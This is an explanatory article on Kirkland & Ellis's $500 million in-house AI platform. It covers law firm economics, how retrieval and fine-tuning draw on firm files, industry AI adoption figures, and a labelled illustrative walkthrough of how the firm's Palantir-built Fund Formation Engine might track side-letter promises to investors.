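# Kirkland's $500 Million AI Platform and the Bid for Weil Gotshal's Name and Data

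## How large law firms earn money and use AI

In May 2026 Kirkland & Ellis, the world's largest law firm by revenue, announced that it would spend $500 million on an AI platform built on its lawyers' expertise. Five months later Crosby, a two-year-old law firm whose lawyers review work done by AI software, bid for the name and internal data of Weil, Gotshal & Manges, a Wall Street firm that was closing. Both plans are based on the premise that AI raises the value of what a law firm already knows, though they differ in most other ways. Judging that premise requires understanding how such firms make money and how AI software can draw on their files.

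### Partners, associates and hourly rates

Lawyers who work at the firm, called equity partners, own nearly every large American law firm. Each holds a share of the firm and is paid from its profits. Non-equity partners rank below them and have the title but no ownership. Associates rank below both and are salaried lawyers whose hours the firm bills to clients. Kirkland had 595 equity partners and 1,228 non-equity partners in 2025, as Nicholl (2026) reported from preliminary figures in The American Lawyer, a trade magazine.

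Large law firms earn most of their money through the billable hour, charging clients an hourly rate for lawyers' time. About 90% of what clients spend on outside lawyers is still billed this way, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026). At firms in the Am Law 100, a ranking of the hundred US firms with the highest revenue, the average lawyer's standard rate passed $1,000 an hour in 2025, compared with around $600 at other firms.

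A law firm's owners, its equity partners, profit from the difference between what a client pays for an hour of a lawyer's time and what that hour costs the firm. For illustration, an associate who bills 1,800 hours a year at $700 an hour records $1.26 million of time. Partners write off some of that and clients refuse to pay for some of the rest. On average, firms collect 85.6% of the value of associates' time, or about $1.08 million in this example. If the associate's salary, benefits and share of rent and support staff come to $600,000, nearly $480,000 is left for the equity partners. A partner who keeps five such associates busy therefore earns a good deal from their work.

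Kirkland ranked first by revenue in 2025 with $10.56 billion, followed by Latham & Watkins with $8.3 billion, according to Above the Law's *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out, And Surprise* (2026). Kirkland's net income was $6.62 billion, or $11.1 million for each equity partner.

Technology counts as overhead, along with rent and support staff, so spending on software reduces what partners take home unless it brings in new fees or saves other costs. If Kirkland had spent an extra $100 million on AI in 2025 and earned nothing from it, each equity partner would have received about $168,000 less, or 1.5% of that year's profit. Kirkland's partners could easily absorb that, but at a firm with a tenth of Kirkland's profit, the same spending would have taken 15%.

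Law firms mostly cannot ask outside investors to carry such a cost, as a company in another industry might. Rule 5.4 in the New York State Bar Association's *NY Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) forbids lawyers to practice in a for-profit firm in which a nonlawyer owns any interest or, with narrow exceptions, to share legal fees with nonlawyers. The official reason is to protect lawyers' independent judgment from people who have money at stake. Most US jurisdictions have a similar ban, according to APRL (2024), an association of lawyers who specialize in professional ethics. The District of Columbia has allowed some nonlawyer ownership since 1991, according to the D.C. Bar. A firm can still borrow, but the partners repay the loan out of later profits. The burden also falls unevenly across generations, because a partner three years from retirement helps pay for a system whose returns may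 go mostly to younger colleagues.

Partners have so far had little reason to complain about technology spending, because profits have grown faster. At the average firm, technology spending rose 9.7% in 2025 and spending on knowledge management tools rose 10.5%, while profits rose 13%. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI products to law firms, warned that firms were spending as if the boom would last.

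The main alternative to the billable hour is value-based pricing, in which the fee depends on the job or its outcome instead of the hours spent. It can be a fixed fee for a predictable task, a payment that depends on success, or a subscription for continuing advice. If software cuts the time needed for a draft from ten hours to two, a firm that bills by the hour at an unchanged rate loses eight hours of revenue, while a firm on a fixed fee collects the same fee for less work.

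### Institutional knowledge and precedent documents

A firm's institutional knowledge is what it knows from past work. Some of it sits in documents: contracts, drafts, memos, emails to clients. The rest is in lawyers' heads, such as a partner's memory that a certain buyer always resists a certain clause and always gives way in the end. Lawyers reuse the written part constantly. They seldom start a contract from a blank page. They start from a precedent document, an earlier contract or a template that they adapt to the new deal. (The word "precedent" here has nothing to do with court rulings.)

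Lawyers draft merger agreements, for example, from earlier ones. When one public company buys another, the deal team first collects what Sawyer (2025), in *Merger Agreements Are Too Long*, calls a "reference set": published merger agreements of the other side, its main competitors and its usual law firm. Software, which now includes AI, helps the lawyers assemble a first draft from these. They then change the price, parties and conditions, and negotiate the rest with the other side, often by pointing to what similar companies accepted last year. Sawyer, who co-heads the mergers practice at the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell, thinks the resulting agreements are too long. The average agreement ran to about 50 pages in 2000 and has more than doubled since, because lawyers add clauses from each new source and rarely remove any.

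The most detailed evidence on the practice predates generative AI. *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements* (Anderson and Manns, 2016) used text analysis to trace each of 12,000 public-company merger agreements from a 20-year period to the earlier agreement it was based on. Lawyers routinely rewrote more than half of the text, although the substance of the provisions stayed much the same. In most cases, even lawyers at the same firm showed no sign of using a standard template. Lawyers tended to start from an agreement they knew rather than one from a more similar deal, and sometimes left details of the old deal in the new contract by mistake.

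At least for mergers, much of a large firm's knowledge depended on who remembered which deal, rather than on well-organized files. Software could help by searching all of a firm's past deals for the closest match instead of the most familiar one. But public-company merger agreements are public, so rivals can copy them too. A firm's own files offer more of an advantage for contracts that stay private, as most do, and through drafts that record what each side asked for before they agreed.

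### How a model draws on a firm's files

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which other products are built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make them. The developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, which sets its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine what it writes in response to a given input. Such a model can write a passable merger agreement because many examples have been published. A firm's confidential files are not published, and there are two main ways to make them available to a model.

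Retrieval means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Suppose an associate wants to know which exceptions the firm's energy clients have accepted in the "material adverse effect" clause, the part of a merger agreement that lets a buyer back out of the deal if the target's business gets much worse. The software searches the firm's files for matching passages, and the model uses them to write an answer, ideally with links so that the associate can check each passage. Retrieval doesn't change the model, so the firm can add a contract and use it the same day, delete it later, or block access for lawyers who do not work for that client.

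Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on selected examples. For example, a firm might collect several thousand clauses as opposing lawyers first proposed them, pair each with a partner's corrections, and train the model until its corrections resemble the partners'. This works well for teaching habits of drafting and judgment that no single document spells out, but poorly for storing facts that change. It is also hard to undo. The firm cannot simply delete a client's documents from the model, because training spreads their influence across the parameters. The dependable remedy is to train again without them. A product can combine both methods.

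Neither method rules out hallucination, which is false output presented as fact, such as an invented court case. Scarcella reported for Reuters in May 2026 that US judges had sanctioned lawyers in dozens of cases over AI-assisted filings that nobody had properly checked. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a federal judge for a filing with inaccurate citations and other AI errors.

### Buying a tool or building one

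Harvey and Legora are the best-known companies that sell AI software specifically for legal work. Lawyers use these products to ask questions about documents, draft, do research and review contracts in bulk. The products run on foundation models made by other companies. Harvey's founders, a litigation associate and an AI researcher, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4 six months before ChatGPT came out. The London firm Allen & Overy (now A&O Shearman) let them experiment inside its offices before giving the product to 3,500 lawyers. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins tell this history in *Harvey's strategic evolution*, published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. They write that much of what Harvey sells is security and control: isolated computing environments, links to a firm's own systems, and walls between one client's matters and another's. They reject the common jibe that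 Harvey is an overpriced "wrapper" around ChatGPT. They also admit that they had never tried the product and do not know whether companies like Harvey can keep their position in the market as general models improve. Legora, based in Stockholm, follows a similar strategy and is Harvey's most prominent rival.

Unlike its customers, Harvey can raise money from investors. It raised $550 million in September 2026, more than Kirkland plans to spend on its AI platform over three or four years. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, put the total raised since 2022 above $1.5 billion and cited a co-founder's figures of more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 3,000 customers.

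Buying AI software is the obvious choice for most firms. Addleshaw Goddard, a London firm, chose to give Harvey's software to more than 3,400 lawyers and other staff, according to Law360's *Addleshaw Goddard, Harvey Partner On Firmwide AI Adoption*. The American firm Polsinelli uses ChatGPT and CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, and adapts them a little. "We're a law firm. We're not a tech shop," its chief operating officer told Bloomberg Law (*Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age*, 2026). Buying is quick, and the vendor does the work of keeping up with new models. Many firms sign one-year contracts so that they can switch vendors.

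The drawback of off-the-shelf AI products is that every rival can buy them too. Alma Asay, chief innovation officer at Crowell & Moring, made this point to Bloomberg Law. Her firm and Clifford Chance have both built their own tools on OpenAI's models. In the Global Legal Post's *Kirkland co-builds AI platform with tech firm Palantir*, Kirkland partner Erica Berthou similarly argues that off-the-shelf products rest on widely available market knowledge and so tend to serve one "common denominator". Dom Conte, who has a commercial interest because his company builds AI tools for law firms, said that firms show vendors how legal work is done by working with them, and that Harvey and Legora now pitch their products directly to the firms' corporate clients.

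A firm that builds on another company's foundation model pays that company for use and supplies the rest itself: file search, the sequence of steps for each kind of task, the user interface, and access controls. It needs engineers, as well as senior lawyers who spend unbilled hours explaining how they work. The firm can tailor the product to its own practice and switch models when a better one appears.

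The leading developers spend billions of dollars training foundation models from scratch, and even a very large law firm's archive is tiny compared with the text they use. Bloomberg Law judged Kirkland unlikely to train one. A firm that wants its own model can more realistically fine-tune one whose developer has published the parameters. Firms can also combine approaches. Kirkland will keep licensing some outside products while it builds its own.

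### How many firms and clients use AI

Almost every large firm now has AI tools. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that described their technology used AI products made for legal work in 2025. In a survey of more than 500 members of the International Legal Technology Association, 94% of firms were "using or exploring" generative AI, up from 80% a year earlier. In Ambrogi's breakdown of the answers by product, *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (2026), general assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Anthropic's Claude compete well with specialist legal products, and Harvey and Legora are far more common at the largest firms.

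| Share of firms using or exploring | All firms | Under 50 lawyers | 700 or more lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| Harvey | 43% | 22% | 84% |
| Claude | 44% | 42% | 64% |
| Legora | 16% | 6% | 47% |
| CoCounsel | 44% | 40% | 43% |

"Using or exploring" is a broad category that includes firms testing a product with a dozen lawyers. Fewer firms meet a stricter standard. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) summarizes survey results showing that 56% of US firms with 150 or more lawyers had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas by late 2026, up from 23% a year before. Frequent use by individual lawyers was somewhat lower, with 47% of law-firm attorneys using AI three or more times a week, up from 27% in 2025, according to Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026). These figures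 are self-reported, so the direction is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Clients have moved at least as fast. Among lawyers who work inside companies, 56% used AI that often. In a 2026 survey of more than 200 general counsel (the heads of companies' legal departments), 87% said their teams used generative AI, up from 44% the year before, according to the Global Legal Post's *Number of legal departments using Gen AI almost doubles in a year*. The teams use or experiment with it mostly to summarize documents, and only 23% of the general counsel were extremely comfortable with it for drafting contracts. Clients' expectations of outside firms are less settled. Thomson Reuters found that more than 80% of senior corporate lawyers did not require those firms to use AI in 2025. By June 2026, in another Thomson Reuters survey that Blake cited, 78% of corporate clients rated quality improvements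 through AI as very important or essential, and 6% said that most of their providers delivered them.

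## What Kirkland committed and what it will own

Nearly every large rival already used AI, so Kirkland could not set itself apart just by adopting it. In the Financial Times' *Kirkland & Ellis to spend $500mn building its own AI technology*, on May 28, 2026, Jon Ballis, the firm's chair, described a plan to spend more than $100 million that year, and hundreds of millions more over the next three to four years, on Kirkland's own AI platform. The money would come out of revenue, which reached $10.6 billion in 2025. Kirkland would also keep paying for licenses to outside tools.

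Reuters reported the same total that day with a slightly different timetable. The Financial Times' wording suggests that Kirkland will spend the remaining $400 million over the three to four years after 2026, or $100 million to $133 million a year. In Scarcella's report for Reuters, 2026 is the first of the three to four years, so spending would have to rise to between $133 million and $200 million a year.

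### Ballis's reasons for building

Ballis told the Financial Times that widely available AI tools were "raising the floor for everyone" in the legal industry, and that clients do not hire Kirkland "for the floor". If any firm can produce a competent first draft in minutes, competence is no longer a reason to pay Kirkland's rates. He wants the platform to give every lawyer in the firm access to the "collective intelligence of our institution". A junior associate could then see how the firm's most experienced fund lawyers answer a particular investor's objection without knowing which partner to call.

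He also wants lawyers to use the platform for a client's whole job instead of opening a separate program for each task. When a client buys a company, for example, lawyers might now use one tool to review the target's contracts and another to draft the purchase agreement. A single platform could carry details of a problem found in the review straight into the draft.

To design the platform, Kirkland collected information from 250 of its lawyers about how they do their jobs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland's $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026), these lawyers work in what the firm calls "AI Pods" and "custom builds", and about 100 of them are equity partners, roughly one in six of the firm's owners.

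Kirkland & Ellis' *AI & Innovation* web page describes engineers, data scientists and senior lawyers "devoting thousands of hours" to the work. If each of the 250 lawyers gave up 40 billable hours, Kirkland would lose 10,000 hours. Those hours would be worth $10 million at $1,000 an hour, which is about the average standard rate at the hundred largest US firms, and partners charge more than the average.

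Lawyers will also have to keep contributing after the launch. Law firms reward lawyers for serving clients and bringing in business, but few explicitly reward anyone for classifying documents or writing down what they know. Ken Crutchfield, a legal industry consultant, makes this point about Kirkland's plan and warns that knowledge systems can start with enthusiasm and then go stale (Crutchfield (2026), in *Is Kirkland's $500 Million AI Investment Really a Bet on Data*). The involvement of so many equity partners is encouraging because they share in any gain, but they will have to give the platform as much time in 2029 as in 2026.

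### CTRAN, an earlier database of deal terms

Kirkland has tried to turn its past work into software before. By 2017 its lawyers had a Corporate Transactions Database (CTRAN), which held data on the firm's previous deals. The Financial Times gave it a "standout" ranking that year for its use of data and knowledge. Kirkland & Ellis (2017) quoted the newspaper on its website as saying that lawyers could see data on a "customized dashboard" and recognize trends in deal terms.

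Such a database is most useful in negotiation. Suppose the other side's lawyer insists that a buyer who walks away normally pays a fee of 5% of the price. A lawyer with good records can check what buyers agreed to in comparable deals and answer with a number. Without those records, the lawyer has to rely on remembered deals, as Anderson and Manns found lawyers do when drafting merger agreements.

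Two commentators see CTRAN as the forerunner of the AI platform. Saunders, in *Kirkland & Ellis has form for building its own technology*, writes that competitors could not easily copy the database and that Kirkland's technology has "arguably" helped make it the largest firm by revenue. Saunders works at RSGI, which contributes to the Financial Times' research on innovative lawyers. Martin (2026), in the Thomson Reuters column *The AI Law Professor*, more firmly credits CTRAN with helping Kirkland reach the top of the revenue tables. Neither offers figures. Law.com attributes the firm's growth in 2025 to its private equity, restructuring and fund work, according to the ABA Journal's *Kirkland holds steady as world's highest-grossing firm*. Better deal data may have helped win some of that work, but nobody has shown how much.

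CTRAN was also easier to build, because prices and fees can be entered in a database as numbers. Ballis wants the new platform to convey how partners exercise judgment, such as when to concede a point or hold out, which partners may struggle to explain even to each other. CTRAN's success shows that Kirkland can organize deal data and persuade lawyers to use it, but it is weaker evidence that the firm can do the same with judgment.

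### Who is building the platform

Published counts of the technical staff differ because they cover different groups. The Financial Times reported that 180 technology professionals were working on the platform, and Reuters specified that they included people inside and outside the firm. A Kirkland spokesperson later told Bloomberg Law that the AI and innovation team had more than 180 engineers and data scientists. Only about 50 people worked as dedicated AI engineers, roughly 35 from partner companies and just over 15 from Kirkland.

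Most likely, the 50 engineers are part of the 180, and the other 130 are data scientists and technologists with broader duties. Kirkland has not said how many of those 130 it employs directly. The firm claims to have the largest AI and innovation team of any law firm, but at the time of the count most of its dedicated AI engineers were not its own employees.

In June, Kirkland had nearly 40 openings in AI and legal technology in Chicago and Houston. An advertisement posted on August 31, Kirkland & Ellis' *Legal Practice Technology Data Scientist*, offered $133,000 to $191,000 a year for a job in Los Angeles. If all 180 people on the team earned $191,000, and benefits and office costs added half as much again, the team would cost about $52 million a year, roughly half of what Kirkland planned to spend in 2026. Engineers from partner companies probably cost more per person. The rest of the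 budget could go to computing, software development by suppliers and the slow work of organizing old files.

Bloomberg Law inferred from the size of the team that the project began long before the announcement. That seems right, because a firm could hardly have recruited 180 specialists and interviewed 250 lawyers in a few weeks. A week after the announcement, Kirkland launched its first tool with Palantir, a data-analysis company with close ties to the US government. Kirkland says it works with other design and engineering companies but has declined to name them.

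### What Kirkland will own

Since outsiders do so much of the engineering, ownership of the platform depends on Kirkland's contracts with them. Ballis told the Financial Times that the outside companies would not be able to sell the technology to others and that Kirkland would "own, or have the right to own, all of it".

A right to own something is weaker than ownership. Kirkland might be allowed to buy a component later at an agreed price, or to take it over if the supplier goes out of business, but the supplier would own it until then. The contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the platform Kirkland already owns.

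"All of it" also cannot include another company's foundation model. Kirkland declined to tell Reuters whether the platform would rely on a specific model. It later confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the design is "model agnostic", meaning the firm can replace the underlying model without rebuilding the rest. Kirkland can own the software around the model and the written record of how its partners work.

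Kirkland may also want to own some of the hardware. It advertised for a director to manage clusters of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, on its own premises alongside Microsoft's cloud services. With its own chips, Kirkland could run models whose developers have published the parameters, and would need to send fewer client documents outside its systems. The firm would not say whether it had bought any chips.

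Saunders argues that ownership gives Kirkland control over its data, how the technology develops, and whether to sell the product. A firm that licenses Harvey has to accept Harvey's prices and priorities. Freshfields, a London firm developing legal tools with Anthropic, agreed that Anthropic can sell the results to rival firms. Kirkland has so far stressed exclusivity. Its spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied plans for a product that clients could use themselves.

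The ban on resale stops suppliers from selling Kirkland's system to Latham & Watkins, but it does not stop Latham from building a similar one. Engineers who have spent two years learning how fund lawyers work will also keep much of that general understanding when they move to another customer. As the owner, Kirkland will have to maintain the system. When a new model breaks an old feature, the firm will have to fix it or pay someone else to.

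### How large the commitment is

$500 million is a lot to spend on software, though less so for a firm of Kirkland's size. The table compares three possible annual spending levels with Kirkland's 2025 results and a round figure of 4,000 lawyers. The first level is the $100 million planned for 2026, and the other two are the annual averages if Kirkland spends the $500 million over four years or over three.

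| | $100 million (2026) | $125 million (average over four years) | $167 million (average over three years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Share of net income | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Cost per equity partner | $168,000 | $210,000 | $280,000 |
| Cost per lawyer | $25,000 | $31,000 | $42,000 |

The full $500 million comes to $125,000 per lawyer. Kirkland's revenue per lawyer was $2.55 million in 2025, according to the ABA Journal. Raising that figure by 1% to 1.6% would cover the annual bill, assuming the extra revenue brought no extra costs.

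Martin, who runs the legal AI company LawDroid and teaches at Suffolk University Law School, calls the plan "a careful, even conservative bet". He argues that the first year's spending, about 1% of revenue, looks like "minimal maintenance" compared with research and development spending in other industries. Software and internet companies spend about 13% of revenue on average, consumer electronics makers 8% to 12%, defense contractors 10% to 15%, and US drug companies more than 20%.

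The comparison is not entirely fair. A drug company needs research to replace medicines whose sales collapse when their patents expire, and a software company's developers make its product. Kirkland sells its lawyers' work, and when they devise a new way to structure a deal, a client usually pays for the hours. Much of what another industry would call research is therefore not counted as research spending at a law firm. The $500 million also excludes licenses for outside tools. Kirkland must be spending more than 1% of its revenue on new ways of working, though nobody outside the firm can say how much more.

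It is also harder to ask partners than shareholders to spend one percent of revenue on research. If investors expect research to pay off in ten years, a company's share price can rise today, and a shareholder can sell at a gain. An equity partner generally has no such shares to sell and may retire before the gains arrive.

Even so, Kirkland's partners can easily afford it. The Global Legal Post's *Kirkland's revenue jumps 20% to top $10bn* reports that average profit per equity partner rose 20% in 2025, an increase of about $1.85 million. The highest annual cost in the table, $280,000 per partner, equals about 15% of that increase. Martin is right that Kirkland's owners are not risking much, because they will still be extremely well paid if the platform fails completely.

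But a percentage of revenue is a poor guide to whether the money is enough to build a good system. Software costs about the same to build whether the buyer has $1 billion or $10 billion in revenue. Harvey can spread its development costs over thousands of customers, while Kirkland plans to spend $500 million on a system for its own lawyers, which is a lavish amount per user.

Other law firms have since announced larger sums. LawFuel's *Morgan & Morgan Bets $1 Billion On Its Own AI* (2026) reported that Morgan & Morgan, the largest US plaintiffs' firm, had committed at least $1 billion. In November A&O Shearman announced $1.1 billion over five years, or about 6% of its annual revenue of $3.7 billion. Most of that is lawyers' time, according to LawFuel's *A&O Shearman's $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026). Each practice is to devote at least 3% of its time to developing AI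 tools and services, which LawFuel values at about $555 million in total. That leaves at most $545 million in cash, or about 3% of revenue a year. A&O Shearman has not disclosed the cash figure and it could be far lower, so Kirkland's share of 1% to 1.6% might be higher or lower than its rival's.

LawFuel describes Kirkland's own $500 million as cash. The Financial Times reported that the spending would reduce partners' profits, at least in the short term, which also suggests cash. But Kirkland has published no breakdown, and Crutchfield asks how much of the total is new. It might include the salaries of existing technologists moved to AI work, or a value for senior lawyers' time. If so, the added cost to partners would be lower than the table suggests.

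### What Kirkland has not disclosed

Kirkland has not said how it will judge whether the platform is worth the money. It gave Bloomberg Law no benchmarks for its return on investment and did not say what would lead it to reconsider if similar AI became cheap and common sooner than it expects. Crutchfield thinks this could easily happen, because companies have often paid for custom technology only to see the rest of the market catch up. Kirkland answers on its website that it is investing in its "capacity to build systems" and not in any specific technology. That is a sensible aim, but it is hard to test, because almost any software project leaves a firm with more capacity to build software.

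It would help if Kirkland reported how many lawyers use the platform each week, how much time it saves on a standard task, or how often partners have to correct its drafts. Some firms publish usage figures. Simmons & Simmons, a London firm that built its own AI platform, Percy, reached 87% adoption among its fee-earning staff within a year, according to Saunders. Adoption alone does not show that a tool improves legal work, but a low figure would be an early sign of failure.

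Kirkland told The American Lawyer in a letter on October 7, 2026, that after 2026 it would also stop giving revenue and profit figures to publications that cover the business of law. The firm argued that rankings could reward quantity over quality and that they miss what matters most in legal work, the quality of service and the results for clients. *Kirkland & Ellis will stop reporting financial information to media* (Carolino, 2026) summarizes the letter and the reaction to it. The American Lawyer's editor, David Gialanella, replied that when a firm refuses to share its results, his staff use "rigorous reporting methods" to fill the gap.

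Kirkland did not mention AI among its reasons. Kristin Stark, a consultant to law firms, pointed to pressure from clients. She said they can see the average profit per equity partner, and as their bills grow they ask whether this is the right use of their money. Three weeks after Kirkland's letter, Paul Weiss, another highly profitable firm, told The American Lawyer that it would also stop sharing its results, according to *Advokatjättarna mörkar vinsterna* (Stenlund, 2026), published by the Swedish business site Realtid. By December the change had become a trend among the most profitable firms, according to *Kirkland already won the financial arms race* (Stanley, 2026).

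Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the AI platform pays off. Kirkland will be spending the $500 million until at least 2028, and for most of that time they will have only estimates of its revenue and profit. Even official figures might not have settled the question. Kirkland's revenue grew 22% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, before it had announced the platform. A gain of 1% or 2% from better software would be impossible to pick out from changes of that size, which depend mainly on how many large deals its clients make.

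Kirkland appears to have published no update on the platform's overall progress or spending between September and early December 2026. Outsiders can still count its lawyers, because the firm lists them on its website. Kirkland stopped announcing its yearly partner promotions after 2024, but the data company Pirical tracked changes in lawyers' titles on the site and found at least 196 new partners in October 2026. That was down from 228 a year earlier and close to the 200 Kirkland announced in 2024 (Peacock, 2026, *Kirkland makes up 196 partners in silent promotions round*). A fall of that size in a single year is too small to attribute to AI, but a count of associates over several years could show whether Kirkland needs fewer of them for the same amount of work.

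## The tools Kirkland has built for funds and litigation

Kirkland has publicly described two parts of its platform. The first, built with Palantir, is the Fund Formation Engine, a system for raising private equity funds. Kirkland announced it on June 4, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland, Palantir Launch AI Tool Targeting Fund Formation Work* (2026). The second is a set of litigation tools, which Kirkland agreed at the end of June to build on software from a company called Syllo. The two parts must guard against different mistakes because fund lawyers must track thousands of separate promises to investors, while litigators must support every statement they make to a judge.

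### How lawyers form a private equity fund

A private equity firm raises money from investors such as pension funds, insurers and university endowments, buys companies with it, and tries to sell them at a profit some years later. It usually sets up each fund as a limited partnership, which it manages through an entity called the general partner. The investors are the limited partners, and each commits a sum that the manager can call on when it finds a company to buy. (These partners are unrelated to the partners of a law firm.) Investors join in groups on dates called closings. After the final closing, the fund takes no new investors or commitments, but the manager can still call money already committed.

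The manager's law firm drafts the fund's main documents. The most important is the partnership agreement, which sets the manager's fees, the division of profits and the limits on what the fund may buy. Investors' lawyers then send comments. The manager can accept a comment by changing the agreement for everyone, or give one investor separate terms in a side letter.

In *The fund manager's guide to side letters* (January 2026), Kirkland & Ellis and the fund administrator IQ-EQ explain that some investors need side letters because their own rules forbid them to invest in alcohol, tobacco, gambling or firearms. Public pension funds ask for terms that let them obey freedom-of-information laws. Investors who commit a lot of money, or commit it early, often get a discount on fees. The side letters for one fund can easily fill several hundred pages. The two firms say nobody publishes data on how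 common side letters are, but they cite a 2025 survey in which 69% of large investors said they had more bargaining power than a year earlier.

Most-favored-nation clauses make these promises much harder to manage. Such a clause lets an investor claim better terms that the manager gave to another investor, usually one who committed the same amount or less. A discount for one investor can therefore spread to several others. Side letters can also contradict each other, for instance if the manager promises one investor a list of everyone in the fund and promises another to keep its name secret. Some terms also affect the fund's accounting. If an investor has opted out of the fund's first purchase, the accounting system needs a rule so that it does not charge that investor for any of the deal's expenses.

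Kirkland had software for handling side letters before it had AI. James Desjardins, a corporate partner and former software engineer, led the development of SideTrack, which the firm launched in 2023. It finds duplicate requests among hundreds of side letters and helps run the process in which investors choose from each other's terms. By December 2024, Kirkland had used it on roughly 700 matters for about 375 clients, according to The American Lawyer's *How Kirkland Has 'Reinvented a Meaningful Aspect' of Funds Work* (2024). SideTrack was not built around AI, and Desjardins, who called the side-letter process "a solved problem at Kirkland", did not think AI would have improved it.

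If he was right, the Fund Formation Engine should be compared with SideTrack, not with associates copying clauses between Word documents. To improve on SideTrack, the engine would have to add something it lacked, most plausibly help with drafting and with judging what to offer. Kirkland did not mention SideTrack when it announced the engine, so outsiders cannot tell whether the engine replaces SideTrack or includes it.

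### How an ontology keeps track of promises

Palantir's main contribution is an ontology, its term for a structured map of the things a business deals with and the links between them, which software can read and update. Artificial Lawyer's *Kirkland + Palantir Partner For PE Platform* quotes Palantir's description of the ontology as mapping disconnected tables "into real-world concepts (like Customers, Shipments, or Facilities)" and connecting them to rules and actions. For a fund lawyer, the things would be funds, investors, side letters, clauses and obligations. One link might record that an investor belongs to a fund, and another that a clause creates an obligation with a deadline. An action, such as a lawyer approving a clause, changes the map, and the software can log who took it.

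With an ontology, the software can check every investor in the fund for a right to a fee discount. Retrieval alone may miss some, because it gives a model only the passages that best match the search. That is fine for a lawyer who wants a few examples to draft from, but a manager who must notify every investor with a right to the discount could breach an investor's side letter by missing one.

Kirkland & Ellis said at the launch that the engine links funds, obligations and past transactions in one system and covers everything from fund documents and side letters to closings and later compliance. The firm has not published the design, so the steps in the following invented example are a likely reconstruction from what Kirkland and Palantir have said about their software.

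Suppose a fund charges a management fee of 2% a year on the money each investor commits. Lawyers for Birch, a pension fund committing $100 million, ask for 1.75% in a 20-page letter of comments. A language model reads the letter, identifies the request as a fee discount and proposes a link to Birch's record. A lawyer confirms that the request has been interpreted correctly. The software then finds what Birch asked for and accepted in earlier funds, as far as the firm's duties to other clients allow, and the model drafts a clause from the closest precedents.

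Before the manager agrees, it needs to know who else could claim the discount. In this fund, a most-favored-nation clause lets an investor claim any term given to an investor whose commitment is the same size or smaller. The software checks the other five investors:

| Investor | Commitment | Has a most-favored-nation right | Can claim 1.75% | Yearly cost to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | $100 million | Not needed | Negotiated it | $250,000 |
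| Cedar | $150 million | Yes | Yes | $375,000 |
| Elm | $100 million | Yes | Yes | $250,000 |
| Hazel | $60 million and $50 million, through two entities | Yes | Yes, if the two count together | $275,000 |
| Maple | $60 million | Yes | No, too small | None |
| Oak | $200 million | No | No | None |

If everyone who can claim the discount does, it will cost the manager $1.15 million a year, or $5.75 million over five years, rather than the $250,000 a year it appeared to cost. The manager may still agree, or it might offer Birch something cheaper, such as a seat on the fund's advisory committee.

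Most of this step is comparing commitments and adding up costs, which ordinary software can do without AI, giving the same answer every time. A language model is useful for Hazel, because a paragraph of definitions in its side letter counts the commitments of its two entities as one. A model can find and interpret that sentence, but a lawyer should read it too. If someone records the two commitments separately, each falls below Birch's $100 million, and the software will wrongly leave Hazel off a list that otherwise looks in order.

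The software can also work out each investor's deadline once it has a record of when the terms went out. If the final closing is on March 1, 2027, and the partnership agreement gives the manager 30 days to send investors the terms they can choose from, the manager must send them by March 31. Each investor then has 30 days to choose. If Cedar receives the terms on March 31, it has until April 30, while Hazel, which received them a week earlier, has until April 23. When Cedar claims the discount, the model drafts the change to Cedar's side letter, a lawyer approves it, and the system updates the fee that the fund's accountants will charge.

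Some decisions are harder to reduce to rules. Many managers give discounts to investors who join at the first closing. Suppose this fund's agreement exempts such discounts from most-favored-nation claims. Birch joined at the first closing but also threatened to leave unless it got a lower fee. A model can draft a clause that describes Birch's discount as a reward for joining early, which would stop Cedar, Elm and Hazel from claiming the same discount. The lawyer has to decide whether that description is true, whether the agreement's wording supports it, and how Cedar would react if it found out. IQ-EQ and Kirkland's guide warns that some regulators scrutinize preferential terms that harm other investors in the same fund.

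A law firm that has handled many funds also has information that never appears in the fund documents. Large investors often send every manager the same standard side letter and say they cannot change it. Some are bound by law, while others have found that managers give in. A firm that has seen one investor's letter in 30 funds can check which clauses the investor dropped, and when. Kirkland says it advises more than a thousand fund clients, so it should have many such records if its lawyers saved the drafts.

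### Berthou's demonstration

Erica Berthou, the Kirkland partner who is the engine's leading public advocate, presented it at AIPCon 10, a Palantir conference. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Showcases Fund Formation Engine at Palantir’s AIPCon 10* describes the 11-minute presentation as a live demo. Her slides showed how the system divides a drafting job among several AI agents, programs that each use a model to do one part of a task. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kirkland & Ellis partner Erica Berthou demos firm’s AI engine* reproduces two of the diagrams and some of her words. One agent gathers useful material from investors' comments and senior partners' earlier work. Another extracts language from model documents, a third drafts new provisions, and a fourth works feedback into each revision. She then showed the result on a screen.

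Splitting the work this way makes errors easier to trace than giving one model a single long instruction. If a draft contains a concession that no partner would make, an engineer can check whether the first agent found the wrong precedent or the third ignored the right one. But each agent also depends on the ones before it. If the first misreads an investor's comment, the rest may produce a polished response to the wrong request.

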